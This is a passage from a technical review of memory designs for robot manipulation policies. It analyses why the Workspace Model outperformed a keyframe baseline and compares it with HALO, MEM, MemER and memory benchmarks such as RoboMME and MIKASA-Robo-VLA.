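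If the arm keeps moving, each plan is based on an image that is already out of date when the first action begins. The delay is about one control step with the Workspace Model and four with the keyframe baseline. Four steps is the longest delay that Chi and colleagues' original Diffusion Policy handled without losing performance. The delay matters less for cubes that lie still than it would for an object on a conveyor belt.

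The gain in speed probably did not contribute to the gain in simulated success rates. A simulator of this kind normally pauses until it receives the next action, so a slow policy loses no simulated time.

The real robot has less time to plan if its policy runs at the rate of the demonstrations, 50 steps a second, because eight actions then last only 160 milliseconds. The Workspace Model could finish its next plan within that time, but the keyframe baseline, which takes 199.5 milliseconds, could not.

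A robot can hide such delays without a faster planner. *Making robots faster by helping them think ahead* (Zewe, 2026) describes VLASH, an MIT technique that removes the pauses between chunks by letting a robot plan its next chunk while it is still moving. A keyframe policy might benefit from something similar, although it would still have to do the computing.

The keyframe baseline is also fast for its type. By comparison, the Gemini queries in BPP take 3 to 5 seconds on average, or 60 to 100 control steps. In the MIT announcement by Shipps, Dashora says the method is considerably faster than agentic approaches, in which a VLM decides during the task what to look up. The measured fourfold speedup is over a small VLM, and the speedup over one queried through a company's servers should be larger.

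The researchers don't name the graphics processor or the task they used for the timings. The task matters because the keyframe baseline queries its VLM at very different rates in different tasks. In CubeDrop it queries the VLM every quarter of a second, except during a pause after each keyframe. In DrawerRecall it stops querying for 65 seconds after it detects the block going into the drawer, and during that pause it should plan about as fast as the strided-history baseline. A modest processor on a mobile robot would probably take longer than 49 milliseconds, and the keyframe baseline's much larger VLM might not fit on one.

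## Why did it beat the keyframe method?

The Workspace Model beat the keyframe baseline by about 25 points, which surprised Dashora and colleagues more than any other result. They had designed the model only to do a VLM's job faster. Its encoder learns only from what VLMs marked in the recordings, so it seemed unlikely to beat a policy that gets its frames directly from a VLM. The keyframe policy also has more information to use, because it receives whole images, while the encoder learns to retain a few patches.

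In the MIT announcement, Shipps writes that letting a VLM-based agent pick details during the task can lead to errors, heavy computation and slow reactions. Only the errors can explain the lead in simulation, because a slow policy loses no time there. The team's own explanations are that extra camera frames make a policy clumsier, keyframes from exact moments make it brittle, and the workspace token gives the policy a smoother input.

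### Do extra frames make a robot clumsier?

The team sorted the failed attempts in simulation into two kinds. In a memory failure, the robot moves well but towards the wrong goal, for example by pressing the button after three cubes. In a control failure, the movement itself goes wrong, as when the gripper misses a cube. The table gives the percentage of each method's failures that were memory failures, then the percentage that were control failures:

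| Method | BalanceBar | DrawerRecall | CubeDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace Model | 0 / 100 | no failures | 100 / 0 |
| Two-frame baseline | 88 / 12 | 71 / 19 | 100 / 0 |
| Strided-history baseline | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 |
| Keyframe baseline | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |

Dashora and colleagues conclude that policies with extra frames tend to remember well but move badly. The BalanceBar results fit this, since neither the strided-history nor the keyframe baseline had any memory failures there. In DrawerRecall, the strided-history baseline often reached for the correct drawer but just missed the handle, and the keyframe baseline sometimes froze while opening it. On the real robot, both tried to grasp the gap between two cubes, or closed the gripper 8 to 10 centimetres above a cube 4 centimetres high. The two-frame baseline managed with the same fixed camera, so the extra frames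 are a likely cause of these errors.

CubeDrop doesn't fit. The table lists every failure on this task, for every method, as a memory failure, but according to the paper's appendix, the strided-history and keyframe baselines sometimes missed grasps. Both can be true if the arm recovered from its misses, or if a miss later caused a miscount. The VLM detects visits to the bowl, not cubes, so an arm that arrived empty-handed would gain a keyframe and might press the button one cube too early. That would look like a memory failure even though it began with a missed grasp.

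The two-frame baseline's figures for DrawerRecall also add up to only 90 percent. This is probably a misprint, but memory failures are the majority whichever number is wrong.

A larger limitation is that the table gives shares of failures, not counts. The Workspace Model's success rates imply 11 control failures in BalanceBar and 8 memory failures in CubeDrop. If the two-frame baseline guessed the bar's balance point, it would have failed about 67 times in 100, and about 8 of those failures (12 percent) would be control failures. On this rough estimate, the Workspace Model doesn't move any better than a policy with almost no history, though adding memory doesn't make it clumsier.

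Other experiments support the idea that extra frames do harm. *Memory Without Curation* describes IMPRINT, a learned memory for large robot models, and tests it on twelve simulated household tasks, six of which need no memory. Giving the robot model extra past frames chosen by a simple rule raised success by about 15 percent on the memory tasks but lowered it by 22 percent on the others. IMPRINT improved success on the memory tasks without this drop. (Max Simchowitz worked on both IMPRINT and Workspace Models, so the two papers aren't fully independent.) In Agarwal and colleagues' block-pushing task, long histories also harmed the robot's pushing more than its memory, but only when demonstrations were scarce. The harm may therefore depend on how much training data a policy has.

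### Keyframes from exact moments

A keyframe policy works best when the frames it gets during an attempt resemble those in its training. If every training frame shows the gripper at exactly the same point in its visit to the bowl, a frame from slightly earlier or later is unfamiliar. Dashora and colleagues call this problem control aliasing.

To test it, the researchers gave the keyframe baseline perfect timings during training and when the robot acted. The baseline still sometimes failed. They then added jitter, shifting the training keyframes by random amounts. Moderate jitter raised success significantly, but larger amounts lowered it again.

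Suppose the gripper is above the bowl from step 40 to step 65, and the ideal keyframe is at step 55. Shifting the keyframe by ten steps gives a frame from step 45 or step 65, which still shows the gripper above the bowl, so the policy learns from several views of the same event. Shifting it by forty steps gives a frame from step 15 or step 95, when the arm is somewhere else.

The VLM itself introduces some jitter. The timing of its keyframes differed from the ideal moments with a standard deviation of about 10.1 steps, or half a second at the simulator's rate. The policy succeeded in about 96 percent of attempts when it was trained on these imperfect keyframes and given perfect ones when the robot acted.

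With perfect keyframe selection, the keyframe policy succeeded 96 percent of the time, about as often as the Workspace Model, which averaged 94 percent in simulation. An exact comparison isn't possible because the team's description of the experiment doesn't name the task. But a policy that succeeds this often with extra frames in its input can't be very clumsy, so much of the baseline's deficit seems to come from selecting the wrong keyframes during the attempt. This doesn't necessarily contradict the failure table, because a badly timed keyframe could disturb the robot's movements as well as its count.

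Dashora and colleagues conclude instead that the keyframe method depends on noisy selection during training and perfect selection afterwards. A real robot can't have perfect selection, but a better VLM might come close. In BPP's mug task, an ideal frame raised success by only 10 points, so Gemini's choices were already fairly good.

*MomentMem* reports less encouraging results. Its benchmark consists of nine simulated tasks in which the robot must remember something visible only briefly, such as where a light flashed. The team followed BPP's procedure and used GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, to detect the key events in recordings, of which it caught 69.5 percent. The team's own selector caught 95.8 percent. It started from a Qwen model half the size of the one in the keyframe baseline, but was trained on labelled recordings of the tasks. The comparison slightly favours the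 selector, because the team had used the same test recordings to choose its best version. A gripper above a bowl is probably also easier to detect than a brief flash.

Missed events matter most in tasks with several events. If a selector catches each of five events independently with probability p, it catches all five with probability p⁵. This probability is 16 percent for p = 0.695 and 81 percent for p = 0.958. To catch all five in 92 percent of attempts, the selector would have to catch more than 98 percent of events.

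The Workspace Model can also be understood as a trained selector, which may be the simplest explanation for its success. Qwen3-VL evaluates every frame without training on CubeDrop, whereas the encoder was trained on hundreds of passes through the demonstrations. Training on many labels averages out their random mistakes, so the encoder can be more reliable than the VLM that labelled its data. The VLM's consistent mistakes would remain.

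The form of the labels may have helped too. When *MomentMem*'s developers marked one exact frame per event as correct, instead of the whole period when the evidence was visible, average success fell from 49.9 to 6.9 percent. The selector was marked wrong for choosing an equally good neighbouring frame. Dashora and colleagues also reduce each event to a single frame, but they keep the event's patch in the salient set until the end of the recording, so an encoder that registers a visit five steps late is wrong for only five of about 800 steps.

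The same study shows how selection errors can spread. MomentMem's selector receives its own earlier choices as input, so an early mistake affects every later decision. When the selector wasn't trained on its own imperfect choices, average success fell to 19.0 percent. The Workspace Model computes each token from the observations, so it doesn't rely on earlier yes-or-no decisions that may have been wrong.

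The strided-history baseline has a different timing problem. *KEMO* points out that a robot that retries a grasp takes longer than the demonstrations did, so frames taken at even intervals show different stages of the task than they did in training. In a block-covering task, a policy with evenly spaced frames failed all 12 attempts, while one with event keyframes succeeded in 3. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the two policies were equally good, the keyframe policy would still get all three successes about one time in nine.

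### Is a smoother memory a better one?

When the keyframe baseline detects an event, a new image enters the policy's input all at once. Dashora and colleagues argue that the workspace token changes more smoothly, so it gives the policy fewer unfamiliar inputs. They attribute this partly to labels from the middle of each event and partly to training on many demonstrations, and their evidence consists of three plots.

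One plot shows which earlier time steps the encoder attends to, averaged over ten runs. Attention is higher throughout the stretch around an important event, with no sharp peak at a single frame, which would make the encoder less sensitive to exact timing. But in their review of earlier work, the researchers say that learned attention maps don't explain predictions and don't correlate with the importance of features. *Memory Without Curation* reports an example from a task where the robot uncovers blocks in a remembered order. Two versions of IMPRINT both attended to the frames that had shown the colours, but only one uncovered the blocks correctly.

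Another plot shows the decoder's slots during HalfAndHalf. As the gripper drops a cube into a box, the probability that a slot is in use climbs gradually past 0.5. The crossing is often slightly off the labelled moment, but the frames at the crossings look very similar, so the network seems to have learned what a drop looks like and not just the labelled times.

However, inconsistent labels would also produce a gradual rise. Suppose the labels are spread evenly from 5 to 15 steps after the gripper arrives. Ten steps after arrival, half the labelled events have begun, so an estimate of 0.5 minimizes the cross-entropy loss. The policy also never receives these probabilities, because the team discards the decoder before the robot acts.

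The remaining plot uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce each token from 768 numbers to a few coordinates. The token moves through this reduced space without abrupt jumps during a demonstration. But the arm and the camera image also change only slightly from one step to the next, so almost any encoder would produce a fairly smooth path. A jump in one of the less variable directions might not appear in the plot. The token also has to change somewhat each time a cube drops into the bowl, because otherwise the memory couldn't count the cubes.

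The plots are consistent with the team's explanation, but none compares the token with a rougher one or shows that roughness causes failures. A direct test would be to fade each keyframe into the baseline's input over half a second and change nothing else. If the baseline then succeeded more often, smoothness would be part of the reason for the token's advantage.

### Patches, points and whole images

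Dashora and colleagues' comparison of training targets is closer to a controlled experiment. They changed what the decoder has to rebuild and measured how often the robot succeeded. The usual target is the DINOv3 vector of the patch that MolmoPoint selected. The two alternatives are the coordinates of the point alone and the average of the patch vectors across the whole image.

| Target | CubeDrop | DrawerRecall | BalanceBar | Average |
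|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% | 100% | 89% | 94% |
| Point | 63% | 100% | 88% | 84% |
| Whole image | 0% | 100% | 91% | 64% |

Nearly all of the average advantage of training the encoder on patches rather than whole images comes from CubeDrop. In the other two tasks, the results are too close to separate with 100 attempts each, so pointing to the objects brought no measurable benefit there.

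CubeDrop is different because the policy has to get the position of each new cube from the token. A cube that fills one patch out of 49 contributes only about 2 percent to the average, so its position is easily lost. The score of 0 percent may therefore have little to do with memory, since a robot that can't find the first cube fails however well it can count.

A point gives the cube's position but not its rotation, which the team suggests is one reason points did worse than patches. This seems plausible, but the paper doesn't divide these failures into memory and control failures, which would have helped to test the explanation.

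The comparison also leaves out a version in which the decoder rebuilds patches from randomly picked frames instead of moments chosen by the VLM. This would show how much of the success depends on Qwen3-VL's event labels. It would have to be judged by the robot's success rather than the decoder's error, because in *Memory Without Curation*, enlarging the memory from 4 vectors to 16 improved success even though the memory became worse at reconstructing the past.

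### A conflict with BPP's findings

The success of Workspace Models is hard to reconcile with two of BPP's experiments. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that teaching an encoder to predict the number of buttons pressed cut success by about two thirds, and that freezing the image encoder also hurt performance. Dashora and colleagues train their encoder with an activity loss that comes close to teaching it to count, and then freeze it.

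If BPP's result applied here, the encoder would count well in the demonstrations and badly in the robot's own attempts. But the robot succeeds in 92 percent of CubeDrop attempts, which requires the token to reflect the right count nearly every time. The Workspace Models paper cites BPP repeatedly but doesn't discuss this conflict.

The disagreement about freezing is the easier one to explain. The frozen encoder in BPP's experiment came from a policy that had used only the current observation, so its training didn't encourage features useful in old frames. DINOv3's training was far broader, and the layers after it learn from whole recordings of the task before the team freezes them.

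Counting is more puzzling, because several differences could each be responsible:

- BPP's encoder learned to predict the count and the robot's actions together. The Workspace Model's encoder never has to predict an action, so it has less reason to pick up cues that are useful only for imitating the demonstrator.
- BPP's policy still received past camera frames, and with them any misleading details they contained. The policy in a Workspace Model gets only tokens and the state of the robot's body.
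- The target in BPP was a bare number, which an encoder can infer from anything that happens to go along with it. A Workspace Model also has to rebuild what the event looked like. In CubeDrop this should add little, though, because the five views of the bowl are nearly identical.
- In BPP's Fixed-Password task, the history consisted of four past frames covering four seconds. Unless the robot typed very quickly, the earliest presses had dropped out of view by the end, and the encoder had to work out the total indirectly. The Workspace Model's encoder has every observation since the attempt began.
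- Two people recorded the password demonstrations, while a script produced those for CubeDrop. Scripted movements are more uniform and probably easier for a robot to stay close to. But a person recorded the demonstrations for HalfAndHalf, where the method also worked.

Action chunk length can't explain the better result, because the Workspace Model's policy predicts shorter chunks than BPP's, which should have been a disadvantage.

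The closest evidence on the role of the action target comes from *Memory Without Curation*, which compares three ways of training IMPRINT on nine simulated memory tasks:

| Training of the memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| Together with the policy from the start, on actions alone | 50.8% |
| Separately on past observations and actions, then frozen | 58.8% |
| Separately, then further together with the policy | 72.7% |

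Separate training helped, which supports the idea that an encoder should learn to remember before it has to help predict actions. Freezing the memory afterwards scored about 14 points lower than training it further, which agrees with BPP. The two teams' findings may therefore be compatible, because in Workspace Models freezing could hurt performance less than separate training helps it. If so, Dashora and colleagues could improve their results by letting the policy's training adjust the encoder, at the risk of bringing back the misleading cues.

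IMPRINT also complicates BPP's claim about predicting the state of the task. During its separate training, the memory learns to estimate what fraction of the demonstration has passed. An encoder could easily meet this crude target by relying on elapsed time, which becomes unreliable once the robot has to retry something. Yet without this target, success fell from 72.7 to 68.7 percent. The four-point difference could be partly luck, but it isn't the collapse that BPP reported. One possible reason is that IMPRINT's memory also had to reconstruct past images and movements during the same training.

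An experiment could separate most of these possibilities by training the encoder to predict either the bare count or the salient patches, on both Fixed-Password and CubeDrop, with the same full history as input. For each target, researchers would train the encoder jointly with the policy, train it separately and then freeze it, or train it separately and then continue training it with the policy. They would repeat every combination with several random seeds and check how accurately they could read the count from the encoder during the robot's own attempts.

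If the bare count worked well once the encoder was trained separately, mixing it with action prediction would be the likely cause of the poor result in BPP. If the bare count failed under every training schedule while patches succeeded, the richer target would explain the success. If both targets worked in both tasks, even when trained alongside the policy, the short history would be the most likely cause of BPP's poor result.

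## How else can a robot be given a memory?

A robot's memory can store past events as words, pictures or vectors of numbers. Either a person or a model can decide what goes into it, and a large model may have to keep running while the robot acts. In a Workspace Model, the policy receives one vector, a person writes the questions that determine what the vector should contain, and the large models run only during training. Other teams have made different choices on each of these points, though one had also moved the large models' work to training three months before Dashora and colleagues posted their paper.

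### Words

A written memory for CubeDrop could be a single line, such as "There are three cubes in the bowl." Text takes up little space, and a person can read it to check for mistakes. MEM, a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses a written summary in tasks that last up to fifteen minutes.

In MEM, Torne and colleagues divide the work between two policies:

(l(t+1), m(t+1)) = high-level policy(o(t), m(t), g)

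A(t) = low-level policy(o(t−K), …, o(t), l(t+1), g)

Here g is the goal, m is the written summary, l is a short instruction such as "pick up the bowl", o is an observation and A is the action chunk. The high-level policy rewrites the summary and gives the next instruction. The low-level policy carries out that instruction using the current observation and the previous K.

To teach MEM to write summaries, the team gave a large language model the list of steps in each recording and whether each had succeeded, and told it to keep only what still mattered. If the robot had put away a green, a blue and a yellow bowl, the summary would mention three bowls in the top right cabinet and leave out the colours. So MEM also uses a large model to label its training data, but the robot itself runs on a VLM with about four billion parameters.

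Another reason the summary has to leave things out is that a full list of past instructions can look unlike any list in the robot's training. The robot did much worse when it was given such a list instead of a summary. In a demonstration, "pick up bowl" usually appears once, but a robot that misses the bowl three times adds that line four times. The summary avoids this problem because it changes only when the robot has the bowl.

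It is hard to describe in words exactly how a gripper slipped, so the low-level policy also has a short video memory of up to 18 frames over 54 seconds. MEM's video encoder compares patches within each frame and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with those at the same position in earlier frames. For K frames of n patches, this takes Kn² + nK² comparisons, rather than the n²K² needed to compare every patch with every other across all frames. With 1,000 patches per frame and 18 frames, that is about 18 million comparisons instead of 324 million.

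In the main experiment, the robot had to clean a kitchen or fetch everything needed for a recipe. The team trained it on 42 recipes and tested it on five in unfamiliar kitchens, with ten attempts at each. Removing either the video memory or the summary lowered its performance considerably. Without the video, it could get stuck wiping the same surface, and without the summary, it lost track of earlier steps, such as which doors it had opened. In a separate test, the same model without any memory found an object hidden in one of four drawers 25 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

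MEM also matched the memoryless model on difficult manipulation tasks that need no memory, so its extra frames did no measurable harm. Torne and colleagues attribute this to the variety of robot recordings and internet videos in MEM's early training. A version given the video memory only in the final training stage used it noticeably less well. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that long histories do the most harm when demonstrations are scarce.

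In *Notes-to-Self*, Haresh, Dijkman and colleagues (2026) had a single vision-language-action model (VLA) both write notes and control the robot. At the start of an attempt, the VLA writes down where the objects are and which steps it plans to take. When it finishes a step, it outputs a special marker and adds a line to this scratchpad, which it receives as input from then on. In one task, the robot swaps two objects. Once it has moved the first, the camera no longer shows where that object stood, but the scratchpad still has the coordinates.

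The team tested the scratchpad on five simulated tasks with 50 attempts each. They report that it improved average success by about 48 percent for a VLA that sees only the current image and by about 11 percent for a recurrent one. The recurrent model has only 130 million parameters, so a written memory doesn't always require a model with billions.

On a real arm, the robot had to put a tomato in a bowl and then return it to its original place. The team at Qualcomm AI Research reports that the scratchpad raised the success rate from 0 to 65 percent, measured over 20 attempts. The robot left the tomato 10.6 centimetres from its starting point on average, compared with 3.2 centimetres for a person steering the arm. The scratchpad evidently helped the robot know which step came next. It is less clear how well the scratchpad preserved the tomato's exact starting position, because some of the error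 may have come from the arm.

### Pictures

*MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) stores keyframes instead. About once a second, a VLM with seven billion parameters receives the last eight frames, which cover four seconds, and up to eight older keyframes. It proposes which recent frames to keep and outputs an instruction for a second model, which moves the arm.

The VLM often nominates several frames of the same event, so MemER groups nominations that are at most five frames apart and keeps the median of each group. If the VLM has nominated frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, MemER keeps frames 3 and 10. The labelling procedure for Workspace Models also groups detections and takes the middle one from each group, which requires looking ahead to later frames. MemER can do this while the robot is running because the VLM still sees every frame from the last four seconds, so it loses no information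 while MemER waits to choose.

The team fine-tuned the VLM on 50 demonstrations per task. For each type of step, a person looked at a few recordings and decided whether to keep the first frame, the last frame or none. The table shows how the real robot did with different inputs to the VLM, in 20 attempts per task. In one task, the robot had to find three objects, one after another, in opaque bins. In the other, it had to put the right number of scoops of two ingredients into bowls.

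| Input to the VLM | Objects found, out of 60 | Scoops too many or too few |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 32 | 61 |
| Last 8 frames | 38 | 26 |
| Last 32 frames | 47 | 12 |
| Last 8 frames and past instructions | 40 | 10 |
| Last 8 frames, keyframes and past instructions | 59 | 13 |
| Last 8 frames and keyframes (MemER) | 59 | 1 |

When a person rather than the VLM gave the instructions, the robot found 58 objects and made no counting errors, so MemER's memory was close to the best possible on these tasks.

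Adding words to the keyframes made the counting worse. This need not contradict MEM, because the words were past instructions, much like the list that failed in MEM. An edited summary might have done better, although it could still leave out something that later mattered. In the search task, the past instructions named the objects the robot had looked for, but not the other objects it had seen in the same bins.

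The keyframe baseline that Dashora and colleagues compared with the Workspace Model used a VLM with no training on the task. Fine-tuning the VLM would probably have made the baseline stronger, but it would still have needed a large model on the robot. In the MemER paper, Sridhar and colleagues used recorded attempts at the search task to compare a fine-tuned VLM with two 2025 models that had not been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned VLM chose the right instruction 80 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5 and 21 percent for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

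Finding objects in bins partly depends on remembering places. DAAAM, an MIT system from June 2026, does this on a larger scale by building a searchable map of objects and places. The map helps a robot find a tool it passed earlier, but it doesn't track progress through a task. In CubeDrop, the bowl's map entry would be the same after the second cube as after the fifth, so the robot would need another way to count the drops. Sridhar and colleagues also say that maps are hard to use in manipulation because the robot keeps changing the scene.

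### Learning what to look up

*Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a policy that keeps nearly everything and learns what to retrieve. Every eight steps, it adds camera images and past actions to its memory as vectors. The memory has room for 192 to 3,840 entries, depending on the task. At each decision, the policy scores all entries against a query computed from the current situation and the task instruction, then applies attention to only the eight highest-scoring entries.

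The selection concentrates attention on the important entries. Suppose one entry scores 5 and the other 3,839 score 0. Ordinary attention would give the important entry less than 4 percent of the weight and the rest to irrelevant moments. With only eight entries left, the important one gets about 95 percent.

The selection helps only if the scores are right. A network trained only to imitate actions may give high scores to moments that merely accompany the right action in the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues therefore also train it to answer questions about the past, which large models write in advance:

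1. SAM3, a model that locates objects in images, and GPT-4o-mini turn each demonstration into a text that lists objects, positions and events by frame number.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives this text, a description of the task and some randomly chosen frame numbers. For each frame, it writes a question that requires memory and is useful for the task, together with the answer.
3. GPT-4o grades each pair from 1 to 5 for correctness and relevance, and the team discards those that score 1 or 2. About a fifth of the pairs drop out during filtering.

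The team chose frames at random because the language model otherwise asked mostly about the beginning of a recording. They generated 20,000 to 30,000 question-answer pairs per task. One question asks how many loaves of bread a camera showed in frame 26, and another asks where a bottle of olive oil was in frame 58. The answer may be a number, the coordinates of a box around the object, or a few words about what has happened so far.

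The questions and the actions train the same network:

L = L_action + λ · L_answer

The first term measures how far the predicted actions are from the recorded ones, and the second measures the errors in the answers. The weight λ is 0.1 or 1. Because both outputs depend on the same retrieval step, learning to find the bottle to answer a question should also help the robot find it to choose a movement. When the robot acts, it uses only a six-layer transformer, a frozen vision network and a few small layers, without the questions or the models that wrote them.

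### What the questions added

Shah and colleagues presented HALO at the 2026 conference Robotics: Science and Systems. They tested it on four simulated household tasks. The robot had to fetch an object it had seen earlier, return an item to the container it came from, store a given number of objects, or heat a stove for a given time. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for HALO and some of the alternatives:

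| Memory | Fetch | Return | Store | Heat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the whole history | 26 | 23 | 12 | 27 | 22 |
| Text summaries written by a VLM | 36 | 13 | 21 | 0 | 18 |
| Features chosen by hand-written rules | 68 | 15 | 21 | 13 | 29 |
| Whole history in one vector | 53 | 25 | 17 | 40 | 34 |
| HALO without questions | 42 | 29 | 17 | 37 | 31 |
| HALO | 64 | 32 | 26 | 40 | 41 |

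Retrieving only eight entries raises success by 9 points over attention to everything, and the questions add about another 9. The paper's introduction gives the gain from the questions as 7 points, but its table supports the larger figure. The questions helped most with fetching, where success rose by 22 points, and hardly helped with heating or returning.

With 50 attempts per task, the gain from the questions is barely larger than chance would normally produce. Some of the scores are odd percentages, which can't come from 50 attempts, so the team may have averaged several evaluations. The best number of entries to retrieve is also uncertain. In a separate test, success was 40 percent with four entries, 52 with eight, 48 with twelve, 33 with sixteen and 44 with twenty-four. If eight were really the best number, success would normally fall more smoothly on either side of it.

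On real robots, HALO succeeded in 55 percent of 100 attempts across five tasks, including one that required heating a stove for up to eight minutes. A policy that attended to the whole history succeeded in 36 percent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the real-robot test didn't include the policy without questions, so the gain could come mostly from retrieving fewer entries.

The policy with a one-vector memory averaged 34 percent, slightly more than HALO without questions, although Shah and colleagues argue that compressing the past loses details a robot needs. HALO scored higher only when trained with the questions, and the one-vector memory never received that training. A fairer test would train both memories on the same questions. Workspace Models come close to a one-vector memory with such training, since they compress the past into one vector and learn from VLM labels,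 but no team has compared them with HALO on the same tasks.

### Answering questions or rebuilding patches

HALO and Workspace Models both learn from labels that large models produce in advance, but the labels make different demands on the memory. HALO's network has to find one fact in response to a question, so a question about the bread doesn't require it to retrieve the olive oil. The Workspace Model's decoder gets no question and has to rebuild all the salient patches from the current token. After four cubes, the token must represent both four visits to the bowl and the position of the next cube.

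HALO can retrieve different entries at each stage of a task, and an entry it hasn't used for six minutes is still available when it becomes relevant. The Workspace Model's policy can't retrieve anything, so it depends on what the encoder put into the last two tokens.

The labels also contain different information. HALO's answers are text, which can give a count, a sequence of events or a position. A patch vector describes what part of the image looked like, such as the tilt of the bar in BalanceBar. An answer could also describe the tilt, but only if the question asked about it. This limits HALO less than it limits a purely written memory, because HALO's policy still retrieves the stored image vectors and learns from the actions which ones it needs.

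HALO requires less human planning than Workspace Models, which use hand-written prompts. A person describes the task, and the language model generates questions from throughout the recording. But this gives people less control over what the network is trained to do. Many of the published questions are about an object's position in a numbered frame, which may teach the network to look things up by time even when time is irrelevant to the task.

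Dashora and colleagues freeze the memory before they train the policy, while Shah and colleagues train on questions and actions together. When Shah's team trained on questions first and actions afterwards, the success rate for fetching fell from 64 to 44 percent, close to the 42 percent reached without any questions. They suspect that the network forgot what it had learned from the questions. Freezing would prevent that, so the result doesn't count against Workspace Models, but it conflicts with the results for IMPRINT, which did best with separate training followed by further training with the policy.

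### How new is the idea?

Dashora and colleagues present training-time supervision as their alternative to running a VLM on the robot, but HALO had already used such supervision in June 2026. The HALO paper also reports that a learned memory beat summaries written by a VLM, 41 percent to 18, which resembles the result that most surprised Dashora and colleagues. They suggest text supervision as future work, although HALO's question-answer pairs are already a form of it. They don't cite HALO, but the papers are three months apart, so the two teams may well have worked in parallel.

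Earlier work had already used large models to teach a small memory. Workspace Models introduces a new form of that memory, a single token from which a decoder must rebuild a changing set of image patches, and which then replaces the camera images in the policy's input. Its keyframe baseline also allows a comparison missing from HALO's experiments, between a VLM's labels and the same VLM's choices during the task.

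### Can the designs be ranked?

The designs differ as follows on the three points from the beginning:

| Design | Memory the policy uses | Who decides what to keep | Large model while acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace Model | One vector per time step | A person writes prompts, VLMs label recordings | No |
| HALO | Eight retrieved vectors | The policy, guided by questions from a language model | No |
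| MemER | Keyframes, passed on as instructions | A fine-tuned VLM, following a person's rules | Yes |
| MEM | Written summary and recent video | The robot's own model, taught by a language model | Yes |
| Notes-to-Self | Written plan and progress | The robot's own model, taught from labelled steps | Usually |

Their published success rates can't be used to rank them, because the tasks and training differed. The Workspace Model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts at CubeDrop, which always requires five cubes and came with 272 demonstrations. HALO succeeded in 26 percent of attempts at storing objects, where the number of objects varies between attempts and the team had 50 demonstrations. MemER scored above 90 percent on each of its three tasks with the same pair of models, whereas Dashora and colleagues trained new networks for each task. They also did not run any of the systems that rely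 on written summaries.

Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, come closest to a fair ranking. They gave the same VLA, π0.5, different kinds of memory and trained each version on the same 1,600 demonstrations of 16 simulated tasks. They also rebuilt MemER with a smaller VLM. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on four of the tasks and the average over all 16:

| Memory | Count cubes into a bin | Press at the right moment | Find a covered cube | Copy a path | Average |
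|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 7 | 22 | 5 | 18 |
| Best recurrent memory | 35 | 4 | 22 | 6 | 22 |
| Written instructions with coordinates | 52 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 33 |
| MemER | 57 | 0 | 72 | 12 | 42 |
| Evenly spaced past frames | 40 | 42 | 25 | 67 | 45 |

No type of memory was best on every task. On the task most like CubeDrop, counting cubes into a bin, simple written instructions without coordinates did best, at 78 percent. Past frames worked best where the robot had to copy a movement or time an action. When the simulator supplied perfect instructions with coordinates, average success rose to 84 percent, so the VLM writing the instructions limited success more than the use of written instructions did.

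Evenly spaced frames worked well for Dai and colleagues but poorly as the strided-history baseline for Workspace Models, and the two versions differ. Dai and colleagues started from a large robot model with extensive earlier training. They also kept the memory separate from the current image and used it only to adjust the part of the model that predicts actions. Average success fell from 45 percent to 31 percent when they added the frames to the model's input instead, so how a memory enters the policy can matter more than what kind of memory it is.

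Among the better memories, written instructions needed about three times as much computing as the model without memory, MemER needed nearly five times as much, and past frames needed only modestly more. A real robot succeeded in 25 of 40 attempts with past frames, 19 with written instructions and 4 without memory. The comparison didn't include HALO or Workspace Models, so it doesn't show how they rank against these methods.

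### A benchmark that could compare them

*MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger set of tests, with 90 simulated tasks covering ten types of memory. Each task has a written instruction and 250 demonstrations. Besides counts and places, a robot may have to remember the order of a sequence, follow a hidden object as it moves, or carry out a planned action after finishing something else. Ten of the tasks need no memory and serve as controls.

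The benchmark also measures the "information gap", the time from the last moment a cue is available to the start of the phase in which the robot has to act on it. In DrawerRecall, the gap would begin when the drawer closes on the block. Cherepanov and colleagues could calculate it for 70 tasks. In 28 of them, it is longer than 16 frames (1.6 seconds at the benchmark's rate), the widest window among the robot models they reviewed. In 15 others, it is zero, because the robot must act as soon as the cue disappears. The robot may still need to remember the cue while it acts, so a short gap doesn't make a task easy.

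So far the team has tested only π0.5 without a memory, on 14 of the tasks with 20 attempts each. It succeeded in 21 percent of attempts. In seven of these tasks, the robot has to choose among equally likely options. It succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts at these, close to the 35 or so expected from a robot that moved perfectly but guessed. This suggests that the tasks are hard to solve without remembering, as tasks in a memory benchmark should be.

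Some evidence also suggests that a memory helps on such tasks. Cherepanov and colleagues cite results for μVLA, a model that some of them helped develop. Adding a recurrent memory raised its success rate from 42 to 84 percent on five tasks it had trained on, and from 7 to 23 percent on 18 others. *MemoryVLA* (2025) describes another memory, which its developers tested on five tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. This memory improved average success by 11.8 percent over the previous best method, and success on a shell game by 41 percent.

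MIKASA-Robo-VLA could be used for much of the missing comparison. It runs in ManiSkill3, the simulator that Dashora and colleagues used, and has 250 demonstrations per task, close to their 272. A fair test would train the Workspace Model, HALO and a written memory on the same recordings, with the same action chunks. The chunks need to match because, in the μVLA experiments, changing how many actions the robot carried out before looking again shifted success on individual tasks by up to 65 points.

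Some designs would need additional labels. MEM and MemER learn from recordings that are divided into steps. RoboMME's recordings are, but MIKASA-Robo-VLA's don't appear to be. For a Workspace Model, someone would have to write prompts for 26 families of tasks, and some of these tasks would be hard to capture by marking a few events. For example, a robot that has to retrace a shape needs to remember the whole path, and eight patches might not be enough to describe it.

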